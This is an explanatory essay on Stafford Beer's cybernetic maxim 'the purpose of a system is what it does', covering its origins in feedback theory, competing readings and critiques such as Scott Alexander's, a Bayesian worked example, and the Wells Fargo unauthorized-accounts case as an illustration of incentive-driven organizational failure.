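# "The purpose of a system is what it does": the cybernetic maxim and its use in reading groups of AI agents

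## Where the maxim comes from

"The purpose of a system is what it does" is a maxim of Stafford Beer (1926–2002), a British consultant who applied cybernetics, the study of regulation and feedback, to the running of firms and governments. Writers often shorten it to POSIWID. Someone who follows the maxim infers a system's purpose from what it persistently does, and gives little weight to what its designers, operators or promoters say it is for. A railway is a system, and so is a group of AI agents, which are programs that choose their own actions and whose joint behavior may surprise the people who started them.

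In the 1940s, the first cyberneticists tried to explain how a machine can have a purpose when it has no wishes. Beer's maxim builds on their answer.

### Beer and cybernetics

Cybernetics in its modern form dates from 1948, when the American mathematician Norbert Wiener published a book of that name, subtitled "control and communication in the animal and the machine". He took the name from the Greek word for steersman. Glanville (2024) recounts in *Cybernetics* that Wiener felt he had to invent a term because he knew of no existing word for the ideas he wanted to bring together. Metaphorum, an organization that carries on Beer's work, lists Beer among the early pioneers, along with the psychiatrist Ross Ashby and the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead. It describes cybernetics as a search for principles that hold in every discipline.

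In *The Viable System Model* (1989), Beer traced his main idea to the year he spent, from 1947 to 1948, as an army psychologist with a unit of 180 soldiers, none of whom could read. Visitors found the unit extraordinary as a whole, and Beer began to suspect that regularities in the behavior of individuals might reappear in the group. He pursued the idea as production controller of a steelworks, later as a consultant, and from 1971 to 1973 in Chile, where Salvador Allende's government wanted help managing the state-run part of the economy. The result was the viable system model, which describes five subsystems that, Beer claimed, any organism or organization needs to be viable, or "capable of independent existence".

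### Negative feedback and the black box

A household thermostat shows the mechanism at the center of cybernetics. If the dial is set to 20 degrees and the sensor reads 18, a switch closes and starts the boiler. When the room reaches 20, the switch opens again. If a window blows open and the temperature drops, the boiler restarts. Cyberneticists call this negative feedback, meaning that the gap between the present state and a target state drives action that shrinks the gap. It is "negative" because the correction opposes the error. Positive feedback makes a deviation larger, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and a hum grows into a howl.

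Anyone who watched a room through a winter could say, without opening the thermostat, that it keeps the room at 20 degrees, even though the device has no desire for warmth. An object that people know only through its inputs and outputs is a black box. Here the inputs are drafts, sunshine and a fire in the grate, and the output is the boiler going on and off. An observer who varies the inputs and records the output can work out the rule that connects them, but not whether a metal strip or a chip carries out the rule, or why the householder chose 20 degrees.

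Beer relied heavily on this method. Among his rules for the viable system, he repeats an aphorism from his earlier book *The Heart of Enterprise*, that it is "not necessary to enter the black box" to understand the function it performs. He had learned the habit in military operational research, the scientific study of operational decisions, where the enemy does not disclose the rules that determine how it responds to circumstances. The method also applies to management, where the obstacle is size more than secrecy, since nobody can follow every transaction in a large firm.

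### How purpose became observable

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) applied feedback to philosophy five years before Wiener's book. Mead later called it "the first great paper on cybernetics", in an interview discussed in Gaian Systems' *Organism and Artifact*. Scientists distrusted teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, because it seemed to need a cause that came later than its effect, as if the future oak drew the acorn upward. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (a physiologist, a mathematician and an engineer) wanted to keep purpose and drop the backward causation.

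Their "behavioristic" method ignores an object's inner structure and examines its output (any change it produces in its surroundings), its input (any outside event that modifies it) and the relation between the two. They first divided behavior into active, where the object itself supplies the energy, and passive, like that of a thrown stone. Active behavior is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. Otherwise it is random. Purposeful behavior may or may not use feedback along the way, and feedback behavior may or may not be predictive. A cat's pursuit of a mouse is predictive because the cat runs toward where the mouse is going to be, while an amoeba simply follows the source that attracts it.

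Most of the argument rests on feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues use the term to mean that an object's current distance from its goal, its margin of error, controls what it does next. Their example is a target-seeking torpedo. It receives signals from a ship, and when it deviates from the ship's bearing, its rudder moves to reduce the deviation. If the ship turns, the torpedo follows. Everything that acts on the torpedo acts in the present, so no future event has to cause its behavior. Rosenblueth and colleagues use "teleological" to mean "controlled by negative feedback."

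Rosenblueth and colleagues reject the view that all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to produce random results. A clock is built for a purpose, but its behavior is orderly without being purposeful, because its movement isn't directed toward any final condition. A gun's user can fire it at a target or at random. The wishes of a machine's designers and users therefore don't determine whether its behavior is purposeful.

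Purpose had now become something an outside observer could test for. No instrument could detect a maker's intentions or a creature's wants, but an observer could move the goal and see whether signals from it changed what the object did. Rosenblueth and colleagues mention a machine set to strike a luminous object although it cannot sense light. If the lamp stays still, that machine ends up in the same place as one that steers by the light, so their final positions alone don't tell them apart. Only the steering machine follows the lamp when the observer moves it.

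Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted the essay's largest weakness. They define purposeful behavior as behavior that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and they concede that a definition so vague is "operationally largely meaningless". They try to ground it in voluntary action. When a person decides to lift a glass of water, the person selects the purpose and the muscles follow without further instruction, so purpose in this case, they write, is a physiological fact and not a matter of arbitrary interpretation. That may well be right, but it is a claim about what goes on inside a person, which their own method had set aside. Their narrower definition, based on negative feedback, is easier to defend.

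### The maxim in Beer's books

Beer set out the viable system model in *Brain of the Firm* (1972) and rebuilt it from first principles in *The Heart of Enterprise* (1979). He regarded *Diagnosing the System for Organizations* (1985) as completing the trilogy. The maxim appears in the second and third books.

*The Heart of Enterprise* starts with the word "system". Beer warns in his *Introduction to Heart of Enterprise* that the word is hard to define, and he prefers to treat the concept as a tool that people have to understand through the work it makes easier and the limits its shortcomings impose. The maxim reflects the same outlook. Beer tried it on episodes from his own life, including a wait for spare parts and a railway journey from west Wales, and reached conclusions that he admitted might be absurd. The lesson he drew was that "purpose is imputed to a system by its observer", meaning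 that an observer assigns the purpose after watching the system. He still held this view ten years later, in 1989, when he wrote that the biggest confusion of his professional life concerned the purpose of a health system. That question had as many answers as there were interests involved, and he thought observers' imputations of purpose "probably idiosyncratic".

The fullest statement of the maxim is on page 99 of Beer's *Diagnosing the System for Organizations*, after a diagram of a feedback cycle. The cycle begins with a viable system in State 1. A purpose inspires the system, and its proper inputs, together with perturbations (disturbances), require it to act. Its actions leave it in a new condition, State 2. In a passage that Harish (2022) quotes in *A Constructivist's View of POSIWID*, Beer then writes that a good observer will "impute the purpose of the system" by looking at what it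 does, and therefore at the State 2 it ends up in. From this he derives the maxim, which he calls the "key aphorism".

Suppose the system is a bakery, a type of business Beer advised. In State 1 it has a shelf of fresh bread and some cash in the bank. Orders and flour come in as usual, and then an oven breaks. The bakery cuts the morning bake, sells yesterday's loaves at full price and postpones the repair. In State 2 it has a shelf of stale bread and the same amount of cash, and the next round starts from there. A month later a rival opens across the street, and again the bread gets worse while the bank balance stays the same. The owner says the bakery exists to supply fresh bread, but Beer's good observer imputes to it the purpose of protecting its cash.

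A single round would not have supported that conclusion, because one passage from State 1 to State 2 is consistent with many purposes. A bakery might make bad bread for a week, for example, just because its oven is broken. Repeating the rounds under different disturbances rules out some purposes, because the observer can see which quantity the system keeps steady and which it lets vary.

The 1985 passage mentions purpose twice, first as something that inspires the system to act, and then as something the observer infers by tracing the cycle backward from the result. In context, the maxim is shorthand for inferring a system's purpose from its behavior. It sounds like a definition when quoted alone because it uses the word "is".

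The passage is also specifically about viable systems. Beer had modeled these from the early 1950s as interlocking homeostats, which hold some quantity steady through feedback. An industrial operation, for example, balances against its management on one side and its market on the other. These systems therefore contain the kind of feedback loop that Rosenblueth and colleagues required for purpose, a requirement that excludes clocks. The maxim on its own has no such restriction, so people can apply it to anything they call a system.

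After stating the maxim, Beer adds that there is no point in claiming that a system's purpose is to do something "it consistently fails to do". This is Harish's version, and Quality Digest also has "consistently". The essay *POSIWID*, which quotes the sentence without its context, has "constantly". "Consistently" is better attested, since the transcriptions that include the neighboring sentences agree on it. It also suits the argument slightly better. A system could fail constantly during one long bad spell, whereas consistent failure suggests the same result on repeated occasions, which an observer of a repeating cycle can report.

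With either adverb, Beer's sentence conflicts with the 1943 essay. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a patient with a disorder of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that they suggest controls feedback in purposeful movement. When asked to carry a glass of water to his mouth, the patient swings his hand in wider and wider arcs as it gets closer, and the water spills. They compare him to a light-seeking machine with badly damped feedback, which overshoots a moving lamp by more each time and misses it. On their account, the patient's movement has a purpose but does not achieve it. If Beer's sentence is applied strictly, there is no point in saying that a patient who spills the water every time is trying to drink.

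Beer went on using the maxim in public addresses. He gave the best-known one in October 2001, when the University of Valladolid awarded him an honorary doctorate. *Kybernetes* published it the next year as *What is cybernetics?* (2002), which calls the maxim "a basic dictum". In the passage that *POSIWID* reproduces, Beer says the maxim stands for a bald fact and is "a better starting point in seeking understanding" than attributions of good intention, prejudices about expectations, moral judgment or plain ignorance of circumstances.

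The phrase "bald fact" is hard to reconcile with the 1989 view that purposes are idiosyncratic imputations. The most likely explanation is that what a system does is a matter of fact, while the observer concludes that this is its purpose. Beer's phrase "starting point" allows this reading, since an inquiry can start from the facts of behavior and then draw a conclusion about purpose.

### Meadows's version

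Donella Meadows, an American environmental scientist and the lead author of *The Limits to Growth* (1972), gave the idea its other widely read form. In *Thinking in Systems*, which came out in 2008, seven years after her death, she writes: "Purposes are deduced from behavior, not from rhetoric or stated goals." Her advice is to watch the system for a while. If a frog turns right and catches a fly, then turns left and catches a fly, then turns backward and catches another, its purpose has to do with flies and nothing to do with the direction of turning. ("Deduced" is a strong word here. Three flies support the conclusion without proving it.)

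Meadows differs from Beer mainly in treating purpose as something that belongs to the system. For her, a system consists of elements, interconnections and a function or purpose, and the purpose, though the least obvious of these, often does the most to determine how the system behaves. An observer infers the purpose from the system's behavior and can get it wrong. For Beer, observers impute a purpose, and two observers with different interests may impute different purposes to the same health service without either making an obvious mistake. Meadows does not tie purpose to anyone's intention, however. She warns that the purposes of a system's parts can add up to an overall behavior that nobody wants.

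Meadows also looks for different evidence than Beer does. If a government proclaims an interest in protecting the environment but gives the task little money or effort, she concludes that environmental protection is not its purpose. Her evidence is neglect, whereas Beer's sentence relies on failure. If another government spent heavily on cleaning its rivers for twenty years and the rivers stayed dirty, Beer's sentence would imply that there is no point in calling clean rivers its purpose, but by Meadows's evidence they could still be its purpose, because the government put money and effort where it said it would.

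## Five readings of the maxim

Beer's statements of the maxim differ slightly, and his readers have added further meanings. People now use it to make at least five different claims, and an argument for one often does not support the others.

An invented example helps distinguish the five readings. A benefits office promises to decide every claim within thirty days but regularly takes six months. Some claimants give up while they wait, which saves the government money.

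| Reading | Claim | What an observer may say about the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Every regular effect of a system is one of its purposes. | Making people wait is a purpose of the office, and so is saving money. |
| Negative | A system's purpose is never what it consistently fails to do. | Deciding claims within thirty days is not a purpose of the office. |
| Method | Begin with observed outcomes and set intentions aside. | Nothing yet about purpose. The observer should first find out how long claims take and what becomes of the claimants. |
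| Evidence | Persistent outcomes raise the probability of a matching aim. | It is now more likely than before that someone wants the delays. |
| Responsibility | People who keep a system whose outcomes they know must answer for them. | The minister who has read the figures must answer for the delays, whether or not she wants them. |

### Identity, and Alexander's attack

Readers who hold the identity reading take the word "is" literally. The technology writer Anil Dash comes closest to this view. In *Systems* (2024), he advises people to start by assuming that "the machine is never broken", so that whatever an institution produces is exactly what its designers intended. When a jail holds innocent people in dangerous conditions because they could not afford bail, Dash concludes that the system is working correctly. He introduces this idea as a useful assumption, but by the end of the essay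 he calls it a "horrible truth" about every system around us.

In *Come On, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Not What It Does* (April 2025), the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander attacks the maxim in this sense. If the maxim is right, he argues, the purpose of the British government is to propose a controversial sentencing policy, stand firm against protests for a while, and then give in when the protests get slightly larger. He calls this obviously false. In his view, the government's purpose is to govern Britain, and it reverses itself because Britons disagree about how it should do so and different factions prevail at different times. He makes the same argument about a cancer hospital, the Ukrainian army and New York's buses.

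Alexander considers the objection that nobody meant the maxim for such cases, and asks what people do use it for. He says no one uses it to prove that airlines exist to fly passengers. In his experience, people use it to support startling conclusions, such as that the police must want crime because they solve so little of it. He searched X for real uses and found that most posts praised the phrase without applying it to anything. Those that gave an example nearly always picked a result the writer hated and claimed that malicious people had designed the system to produce it. Alexander suggests that anyone tempted by the maxim should try saying "No system has ever failed at its purpose" instead, so that everyone would know what they believe.

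This succeeds against the identity reading, which claims that every regular effect of a system is a purpose. A single counterexample refutes that claim, and the exhaust from a city's buses is enough. Alexander's search of X is much weaker evidence, because he gives no count and people who use the maxim carefully may not be posting it there. Aashish Reddy, a writer whose comment Alexander had answered, makes fun of this step in a full reply, *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes What It Does*. Reddy says that Alexander found that random posters were being stupid and concluded that no sensible use could exist.

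### Failing and not trying

Alexander's essay drew so many responses that he published a second piece, *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, to answer them. One respondent, Charles Lehman, argued that the useful part of the maxim is its negative corollary, Beer's sentence about what a system keeps failing to do. Alexander replied that this "seems exactly the same to me, and equally wrong".

Under the identity reading, everything a system regularly does is a purpose, while the negative reading only rules out purposes the system never achieves. Someone can accept Beer's sentence and still say that New York's buses exist to carry passengers and not to emit carbon dioxide, because the buses do carry passengers. A counterexample to the negative reading has to be a system that keeps failing at its purpose. Alexander offers Iran's intelligence service, which keeps failing to stop Israeli infiltration.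 Another is the patient in the 1943 essay who spills his water every time. Alexander may be right that the two claims are equally wrong, but he needs a separate argument for each.

The best defense of Beer's sentence depends on what "does" means. In *Scott*, a thread on the forum The Motte about Alexander's essay, one poster complains that Alexander reads the word as "accomplishes" when it should mean "carries out". On this reading, an army that fights a war without winning it is still doing what armies are for. The poster contrasts the army with an imaginary cancer ward that has no patients and employs only the director's cousins, who are physical therapists. The ward's mission statement still mentions cancer, but the poster would say that its purpose is nepotism.

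On this reading, the counterexamples don't refute Beer's sentence, since an intelligence service that hunts for spies and misses them is still doing its work. The reading is also close to Meadows's test of money and effort. But it leaves the sentence ruling out much less. If the clerks at the benefits office spend their days on claims, a critic can't use the sentence to deny that the office exists to decide them promptly, even if no claim has ever met the deadline. The critic can use it only against organizations that have stopped trying or never began. Beer probably wanted more than that, because he told his observer to judge from the resultant state as well as the actions.

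### Beginning with outcomes

The software engineer Nelson Elhage, who writes online as nelhage, thinks much of the quarrel comes from people meaning different things by the maxim. nelhage (2025) mostly associates it with the technical advice that, to understand a complex system, one should study how it and its parts actually behave, not how someone intends or believes them to behave. For example, an engineer debugging a program should ask whether the part that a message enters really logs the message or is only supposed to. nelhage calls the advice almost a truism, though a useful one, and finds it roughly compatible with what Beer said in Valladolid. The essay *POSIWID* takes a similar line. Its author admits to often looking for a designer's final cause, and that for Beer this is backwards.

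Alexander's counterexamples don't refute the method reading, because advice about where to begin can't be false in the way that a statement about purposes can. The blogger sablegm makes this the central point of a scornful reply, *One Click Wikipedia Test*. According to sablegm, the maxim is a slogan for steering a discussion back to a system's actual outcomes, and a slogan refers to an argument without containing it. For example, nobody attacks "one person, one vote" on the ground that people vote more than once in their lives.

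A commenter on the post rejected the comparison. The commenter argued that everyone who hears "one person, one vote" supplies the missing words "per election", but people do not read a sentence about purposes as a proposal to discuss outcomes unless someone tells them to. The commenter also suspected that the maxim redirects arguments well because people take it literally.

The reader has the stronger argument in this exchange. A slogan can stand in for an argument only if listeners know which argument it is, and Alexander listed nine different things that his commenters had called the maxim's real meaning. One was Chesterton's fence, the principle that reformers should learn what a thing is for before they remove it. Another was that people follow incentives, and a third was that the maxim concerns machines and was never meant for society. Alexander began to suspect that the confusion suits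 people who use the phrase, because it lets them imply things that others would challenge if they were stated plainly, and he recommends that they state their meaning plainly instead.

sablegm's own illustration shows how easily the method can turn into a verdict. Ethics boards are supposed to protect the patients in medical research, but Alexander had once written about a long struggle to get a minor study past one. For sablegm, the board's actual outcome in that case was wasted time and pointless bureaucracy, and anyone who defends the board as a safeguard can be answered with the maxim. But an observer who was only beginning with outcomes would still have to ask whether the board had protected any patients.

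The other half of the method reading is to set intentions aside. Reddy defends this by arguing that an institution contains too many intentions to choose from. Its founders may have wanted one thing and its present leaders another, while the staff want promotion, reform or a quiet life. An average of these might be a purpose that nobody holds. Reddy therefore uses "goal" for individuals and "purpose" for systems. Civil servants may have the goal of rapid change, he argues, but the civil service rewards caution and slowness, and its behavior is the best guide to its purpose. Alexander treats the two words as synonyms, and would say that the civil service has the purpose of bringing about change but perverse incentives prevent it. The two men agree about how the civil service works but disagree about which part of that account to call its purpose.

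Alexander has a better objection to setting intentions aside. A commenter named Tom J had explained the maxim as black-box analysis, which leaves out what people claim a system is for. Alexander compares this to behaviorism in psychology, which may be a useful discipline for some researchers but is poor advice for everyone else. His example is President Biden's ban on selling advanced Nvidia chips to China. Seen from outside, the ban is consistent with a wish to slow down Chinese AI, a personal grudge against Nvidia's chief executive, or a kindly wish to save China from buying inferior chips. A strict black-box observer would have to devise experiments, or wait for more bans, to choose among these explanations. Other people can dismiss the kindly one at once, because they know what the president said, who lobbied him and what worries foreign-policy experts.

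This counts against setting intentions aside permanently, but not against looking at the outcomes first and reading the speeches and memos afterward. A stated purpose is evidence too, and how strong that evidence is depends on what the speaker would gain by lying.

### How much a failure proves

nelhage's other meaning is about motive. When a system persistently does harm, an observer should consider whether its designers or operators intend the harm, whatever they say, and may treat a persistent enough pattern as prima facie evidence that they do. nelhage thinks this is useful but "definitely just a heuristic", to be weighed against everything else known about the case. Whereas the engineering advice tries to stay neutral, this version looks for someone to blame.

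Alexander found that a version of it was the most popular reading among his commenters: if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, people should consider that some hidden purpose, at which it succeeds, matters more. He agrees, but objects that the maxim presents the hidden purpose as the only possible explanation. He distinguishes three views of a failing system. On the naive view, it is always pursuing its stated purpose as well as it can. On the paranoid view, it fails because the people at the top want it to fail. On the balanced view, systems fail for many reasons, including hard problems, capture by special interests and combinations of the two, and nobody can be sure which without looking closely.

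Alexander thinks people who quote the maxim imagine they are moving others from the naive view to the balanced one. He suggests, jokingly, that nobody has held the naive view since the 1980s. He charges that they instead push people from the balanced view to the paranoid one without examining the system. He doesn't measure this effect, and doing so would be hard. It is easier to work out how far a failure *should* move someone who starts with the balanced view.

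Suppose the benefits office has missed its target for five years, and an observer is considering three explanations. The task may be hard, with complicated claims and too few staff. Someone in charge may have a hidden aim, such as saving money by wearing claimants down. Or the office may be broken, with lost files and nobody sure who decides what. The observer gives each explanation a prior probability and estimates how likely five years of failure would be if that explanation were true. To apply Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies these two numbers for each explanation, then divides each product by the sum of all three so that the results add up to one.

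| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of five missed years | Probability after the failure | Likelihood of refusing a cheap fix | Probability after the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Hidden aim | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| Broken | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.2 | 0.38 |

For the hidden aim, the first multiplication gives 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The hard task gives 0.30 and the broken office 0.24, for a total of 0.63. Dividing 0.09 by 0.63 gives 0.14, so five years of failure have raised the probability of a hidden aim only from 0.10 to 0.14. Even if a hidden aim made failure certain, the probability would be 0.16. The failure is weak evidence of a hidden aim because honest offices with hard jobs also miss their targets, and broken ones miss them most of the time.

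Someone then offers the office a cheap fix, an automatic message that tells claimants which document is missing from their file, and the office refuses. An honest office with a hard job would almost never refuse. A broken one might, perhaps because nobody read the offer. An office that wanted the delays probably would. The observer repeats the multiplication, starting from the probabilities after the failure, and the probability of a hidden aim rises to 0.50.

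The refusal accounts for most of the increase in the odds of a hidden aim. The failure multiplies the odds by 1.5, from 1:9 to 1:6. The refusal then multiplies them by 6, which makes them even.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. If an observer began by giving the hidden aim a probability of 0.01, with the other two explanations in the same proportion as before, they would finish at 0.08, while an observer who began at 0.5 would finish at 0.90. Both would have reasoned correctly from the same facts and still disagree about the office. The word "cheap" also matters. If the message would break a privacy rule, for example, an honest office might refuse it with a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.05, and the probability of the hidden aim would reach only 0.27.

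On the naive view, the probability of a hidden aim is zero, and on the paranoid view it is one, so no evidence can change either. Anyone who goes from 0.10 to near certainty because of the failure alone is making the mistake Alexander describes. But the popular version he quotes also mentions that people don't change the system, which can be much stronger evidence than the failure. How strong it is depends on whether they knew of a workable change.

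Reddy sets a similar condition. He would infer a purpose from an institution's bad outcomes if its structure produces them through what it rewards and penalizes, because a different structure could have produced better ones, but not if the problem is simply hard. *The purpose of a system is what it rewards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replaces the maxim with one based on the same idea. Its author, a former Meta employee, reports that the company says it exists to connect people but judges employees by how much time they get users to spend looking at screens and clicking on ads.

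Rewards are good evidence because someone chose them and outsiders can sometimes find out what they are. They can still mislead because, as a commenter under the post points out, an organization may reward the wrong thing by mistake or reward a step toward its purpose. The commenter's example of the latter is a political party that wants change and pays its staff to raise money. If the benefits office gave bonuses for closing claims, it might want to get rid of claimants, or it might be making a clumsy attempt to speed up decisions.

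### Answering for known results

The responsibility reading applies even when nobody has a hidden aim. One of Alexander's commenters, Rob, traces it to Beer's work as a management consultant. Rob supposes that clients told Beer about systems that did not achieve their stated purposes, then defended those systems against change by repeating the purposes. The maxim is a good retort because anyone who continues a system with known outcomes has tacitly accepted them. Rob illustrates this with a joke about a man who keeps losing his outdoor cats to coyotes and replacing them from the shelter. His neighbor remarks that he seems to be feeding shelter cats to coyotes. The man doesn't want the cats to die, but after the third or fourth he can't claim to be surprised.

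A poster in the Motte thread *Scott* reads the maxim the same way, as a demand that people acknowledge the full consequences of a policy "without using intent as an excuse". A commenter on the LessWrong post argues that if everyone involved has long known that a system meant to do one thing does another, and has had plenty of chances to rebuild it, leaving it alone is "as good as a stamp of approval". The commenter admits that this can be harsh, since systems also survive through inertia, lack of imagination and confusion about who has the authority to change them.

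Alexander replies to Rob that the retort would make sense against someone who thought good intentions excused a system from having to change, but that he doesn't really see people arguing this way. He predicts that defenders of current homelessness policy would say that their own group does good work and others must change, that the policy needs more money, or that the proposed reform is a disguised plan to gut it. He may well be right, but an official who asks for more money still has to explain what the last budget achieved, and the responsibility reading calls for that kind of answer.

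His reply to another commenter, Ersatz, is more damaging. Ersatz had suggested that when the people behind a system foresee its side effects and go ahead anyway, those effects are as much a part of its purpose as the benefits. Alexander objects that this makes the word "purpose" meaningless. He is right about the word, but the responsibility reading doesn't need it. A driver who speeds past a school and hits a child is to blame, even though he was only trying to get to work. His blame depends on whether he knew the danger and could have slowed down. By the same standard, the minister who has read the figures is more to blame than a clerk who knows about the delays but can't do anything about them.

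People can therefore assign blame while the aim is still in doubt, but choosing a remedy is harder. As another poster in the Motte thread observes, a system that does harm deliberately will respond to different inputs from one that does it as a side effect. If the minister never wanted the delays, showing her the figures and the cheap fix may be enough to end them. If she did want them, she may stop publishing the figures instead.

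## How the maxim is used to criticize organizations

Rob, one of Alexander's commenters, suggested that a consultant can use Beer's maxim to answer a client who defends a failing arrangement by repeating its stated purpose. This moves the conversation to the arrangement's results, and then to what keeps producing them.

Beer's wait for spare parts is a small example. A car company supplied parts by moving them between repair shops, so slowly that Beer's car broke down in other ways before his local garage could fix it. The company could have said the arrangement existed to get parts to garages. For Beer as a customer, it was a system for not supplying spare parts, though he guessed that for the company it might be a way to tie up less capital in stock.

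A consultant could check the guess about capital by asking whether the company judges its parts manager by the cost of the stock or by how long customers wait. If the company looks only at cost, telling the manager to care more about customers will probably achieve little. Nehrlich (2024), in *The Unaccountability Machine, by Dan Davies*, considers the maxim essential because changes to a system will be ineffective unless they start from the system as it is.

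### Dash, the health-care saying and Davies

Anil Dash, who advises people to assume that "the machine is never broken", argues that people who protest against an institution's harmful effects are telling those in charge that it works, rather than reporting a bug. He therefore wants reformers to make the machine "want something else" by getting everyone involved, especially those in authority, to feel urgency about its real effects. If that is impossible, they may have to dismantle it. He contrasts this approach with a mindless optimism that keeps supporting an institution because it ought to produce good results.

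Dash's warning about optimism is sensible, but it holds even if the machine is sometimes broken. If a coding error makes a payroll program underpay staff, and the employer would fix it if told, the employer needs a bug report. A reformer who followed Dash would waste time trying to change what the employer wants.

A similar saying in health care is that "every system is perfectly designed to get the results it gets." *A primer on leading the improvement of systems* calls it "the central law of improvement". Carr (2008), in *A Quotation with a Life of Its Own*, looked into its origin after her magazine had credited it to a 1984 book. She found people attributing it to the quality expert W. Edwards Deming, the physician Donald Berwick and a cybernetics textbook. She traced it to Paul Batalden, a physician at Dartmouth.

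Batalden later traced the saying to Arthur Jones of Procter & Gamble. According to *Why It Matters* (Conway and Batalden, 2015), Jones said that "all organizations are perfectly designed to get the results they get". His colleague David Hanna passed this on to Earl Conway and printed it in a book. Conway brought it to a council on quality that he chaired with Batalden, who created the famous wording by changing "organizations" to "system" because some health professionals cared less about organizations. The account names Deming as an influence but does not mention Beer.

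People in health care generally use the saying without accusing anyone, although the word "designed" makes it sound like Dash's view. The Health Foundation's *Every (improvement) system is perfectly designed to deliver the results it gets* (2011) says that British health care was perfectly designed both to cut many waiting times from 18 months to 18 weeks and to harm one patient in ten. Presumably nobody planned to harm patients. The saying means that the same arrangements will keep producing the same harm until someone changes them. The Carnegie Foundation's *Learning from Healthcare's Use of Improvement Science* reports Berwick's lesson for managers that merely removing the worst performers creates a culture of fear without improving results.

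Dash traces bad results to a design that someone intended, but the economist Dan Davies can explain them even when nobody intended them. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), he uses Beer's five subsystems to work out where modern corporations lost their accountability. In a passage on Hachette UK's page for the book, he writes that a corporation can take decisions "completely distinct from the intentions of any of the people who compose it". New Books Network's *Dan Davies, "The Unaccountability Machine"* quotes him as saying that a system is not conscious and so has no incentives, but does have "consistent patterns of response to stimuli".

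Part of his explanation is the "accountability sink", an arrangement that prevents people affected by a decision from influencing the system that made it. Working Library's *The Unaccountability Machine* gives the example of a hotel clerk who has no room ready and can offer only a voucher. The guest cannot reach the manager whose decision caused the problem. The system is like a thermostat disconnected from its sensor, which leaves the boiler off as the room gets colder.

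In a review of the book, DeLong (2024) describes accountability sinks as places where things are clearly going wrong but no one is to blame, because the entire system is at fault. The hotel clerk may be blameless, but this is less clear for a manager who knows that complaints never arrive and prefers it that way.

### The Wells Fargo accounts

In September 2016, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, penalized Wells Fargo because the bank's employees had opened accounts in customers' names without asking them. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2016) contains its findings, which the bank neither admitted nor denied. The bank's independent directors, whose lawyers conducted 100 interviews, gave a longer account in the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017).

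The four directors who oversaw the report had an interest in placing the blame below the boardroom. It came out two weeks before a meeting for which an advisory firm had recommended votes against all four. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) calls the report nominally "independent" but "in-house". However, the directors also printed many internal emails and figures that embarrassed the bank.

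The trouble was in the Community Bank, the division that ran the branches. Its leaders wanted to sell more products every year, and they relied on cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. They called their sales plans "50/50" plans because they expected only half of the regions to meet them. Each region passed its goals down to its branches, and the bank ranked employees against one another. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a quarterly bonus of $250, and one who made 13 could earn $800.

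Bankers who missed their sales targets risked criticism, a bad review or, in some cases, dismissal. In Los Angeles, district managers put on costumes and formed two lines, and each branch manager had to run between them to a whiteboard and report the branch's number of sales. Every January the bank raised the daily targets.

Some employees met their goals by signing up relatives. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts, and the manager's husband had 21. Other employees used what the CFPB calls simulated funding, in which they opened an account without the customer's knowledge and moved money into it from the customer's existing account. As a check on bad sales, the bank had begun to track whether customers put money into their new accounts, and at one time a banker got credit for an account only if it held $100. Some employees told investigators that the funding requirement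 had prompted them to move customers' money.

The goals also created a positive feedback loop. Each year's target started from the previous year's sales, including unused accounts that managers called "junk", so branches had to open more junk accounts than the year before to show growth.

The bank's own analysis, which covered May 2011 to July 2015, found 1,534,280 deposit accounts and 565,443 credit-card applications that customers may not have authorized. The widely quoted figure of two million combines the two, so it is a count of suspected cases rather than proven ones. The CFPB itself found hundreds of thousands of unauthorized deposit accounts and tens of thousands of unauthorized card applications.

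Warnings had reached the bank long before. The Wells Fargo report describes these among others:

| Year | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Investigators found that nearly a whole branch in Colorado had cheated in a sales campaign. | The bank dismissed some of the staff and set up a task force and training. |
| 2004 | An internal report projected 680 cases of cheating that year, up from 63 in 2000, and suggested reducing or dropping sales goals. | A task force wrote to Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, but left out the report's content. |
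| 2011 | Dismissed staff in California wrote to the chief executive, John Stumpf, that cheating was happening across the Community Bank. | The bank set up another task force. |
| 2012 | The leader of a personnel project recommended an end to rising sales goals. | The bank lowered its goals slightly for 2013. |
| 2013 | The *Los Angeles Times* reported on the cheating. | The bank lowered its goals again, to a level that branches still could not reach. |
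| 2015 | The Los Angeles City Attorney sued. | The bank kept its sales goals until the autumn of 2016. |

The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees for improper sales between January 2011 and March 2016, roughly 1% of the division's workforce each year. Stumpf and Tolstedt took the 1% as good news because it seemed to show that 99% of their employees behaved well. "This is not systemic," Stumpf wrote in May 2015. The directors answer that the 1% included only employees whom the bank had caught, and that a new 1% every year adds up. Telling executives to look at outcomes is therefore not enough, since these executives looked at one and drew the wrong conclusion.

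#### What the maxim brings out

One of Alexander's commenters, Brett, uses the maxim against the excuse that a good organization is behaving badly because of a few bad people. Alexander replies that individuals often are the cause. He gives the example of British intelligence, which did badly against Communism in the 1940s and 1950s partly because some of its staff were Soviet spies, and whose results improved once it replaced them.

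In addition to the dismissals, at least 30% of the employees at Wells Fargo's Community Bank left in every twelve-month period from 2011 to 2015, and the cheating continued. If bad employees had been the main cause, so much turnover should have reduced the cheating. Individuals did matter, since Los Angeles and Arizona had especially aggressive managers and some of the worst records. But Tolstedt held up the Arizona manager as a model for the other regions.

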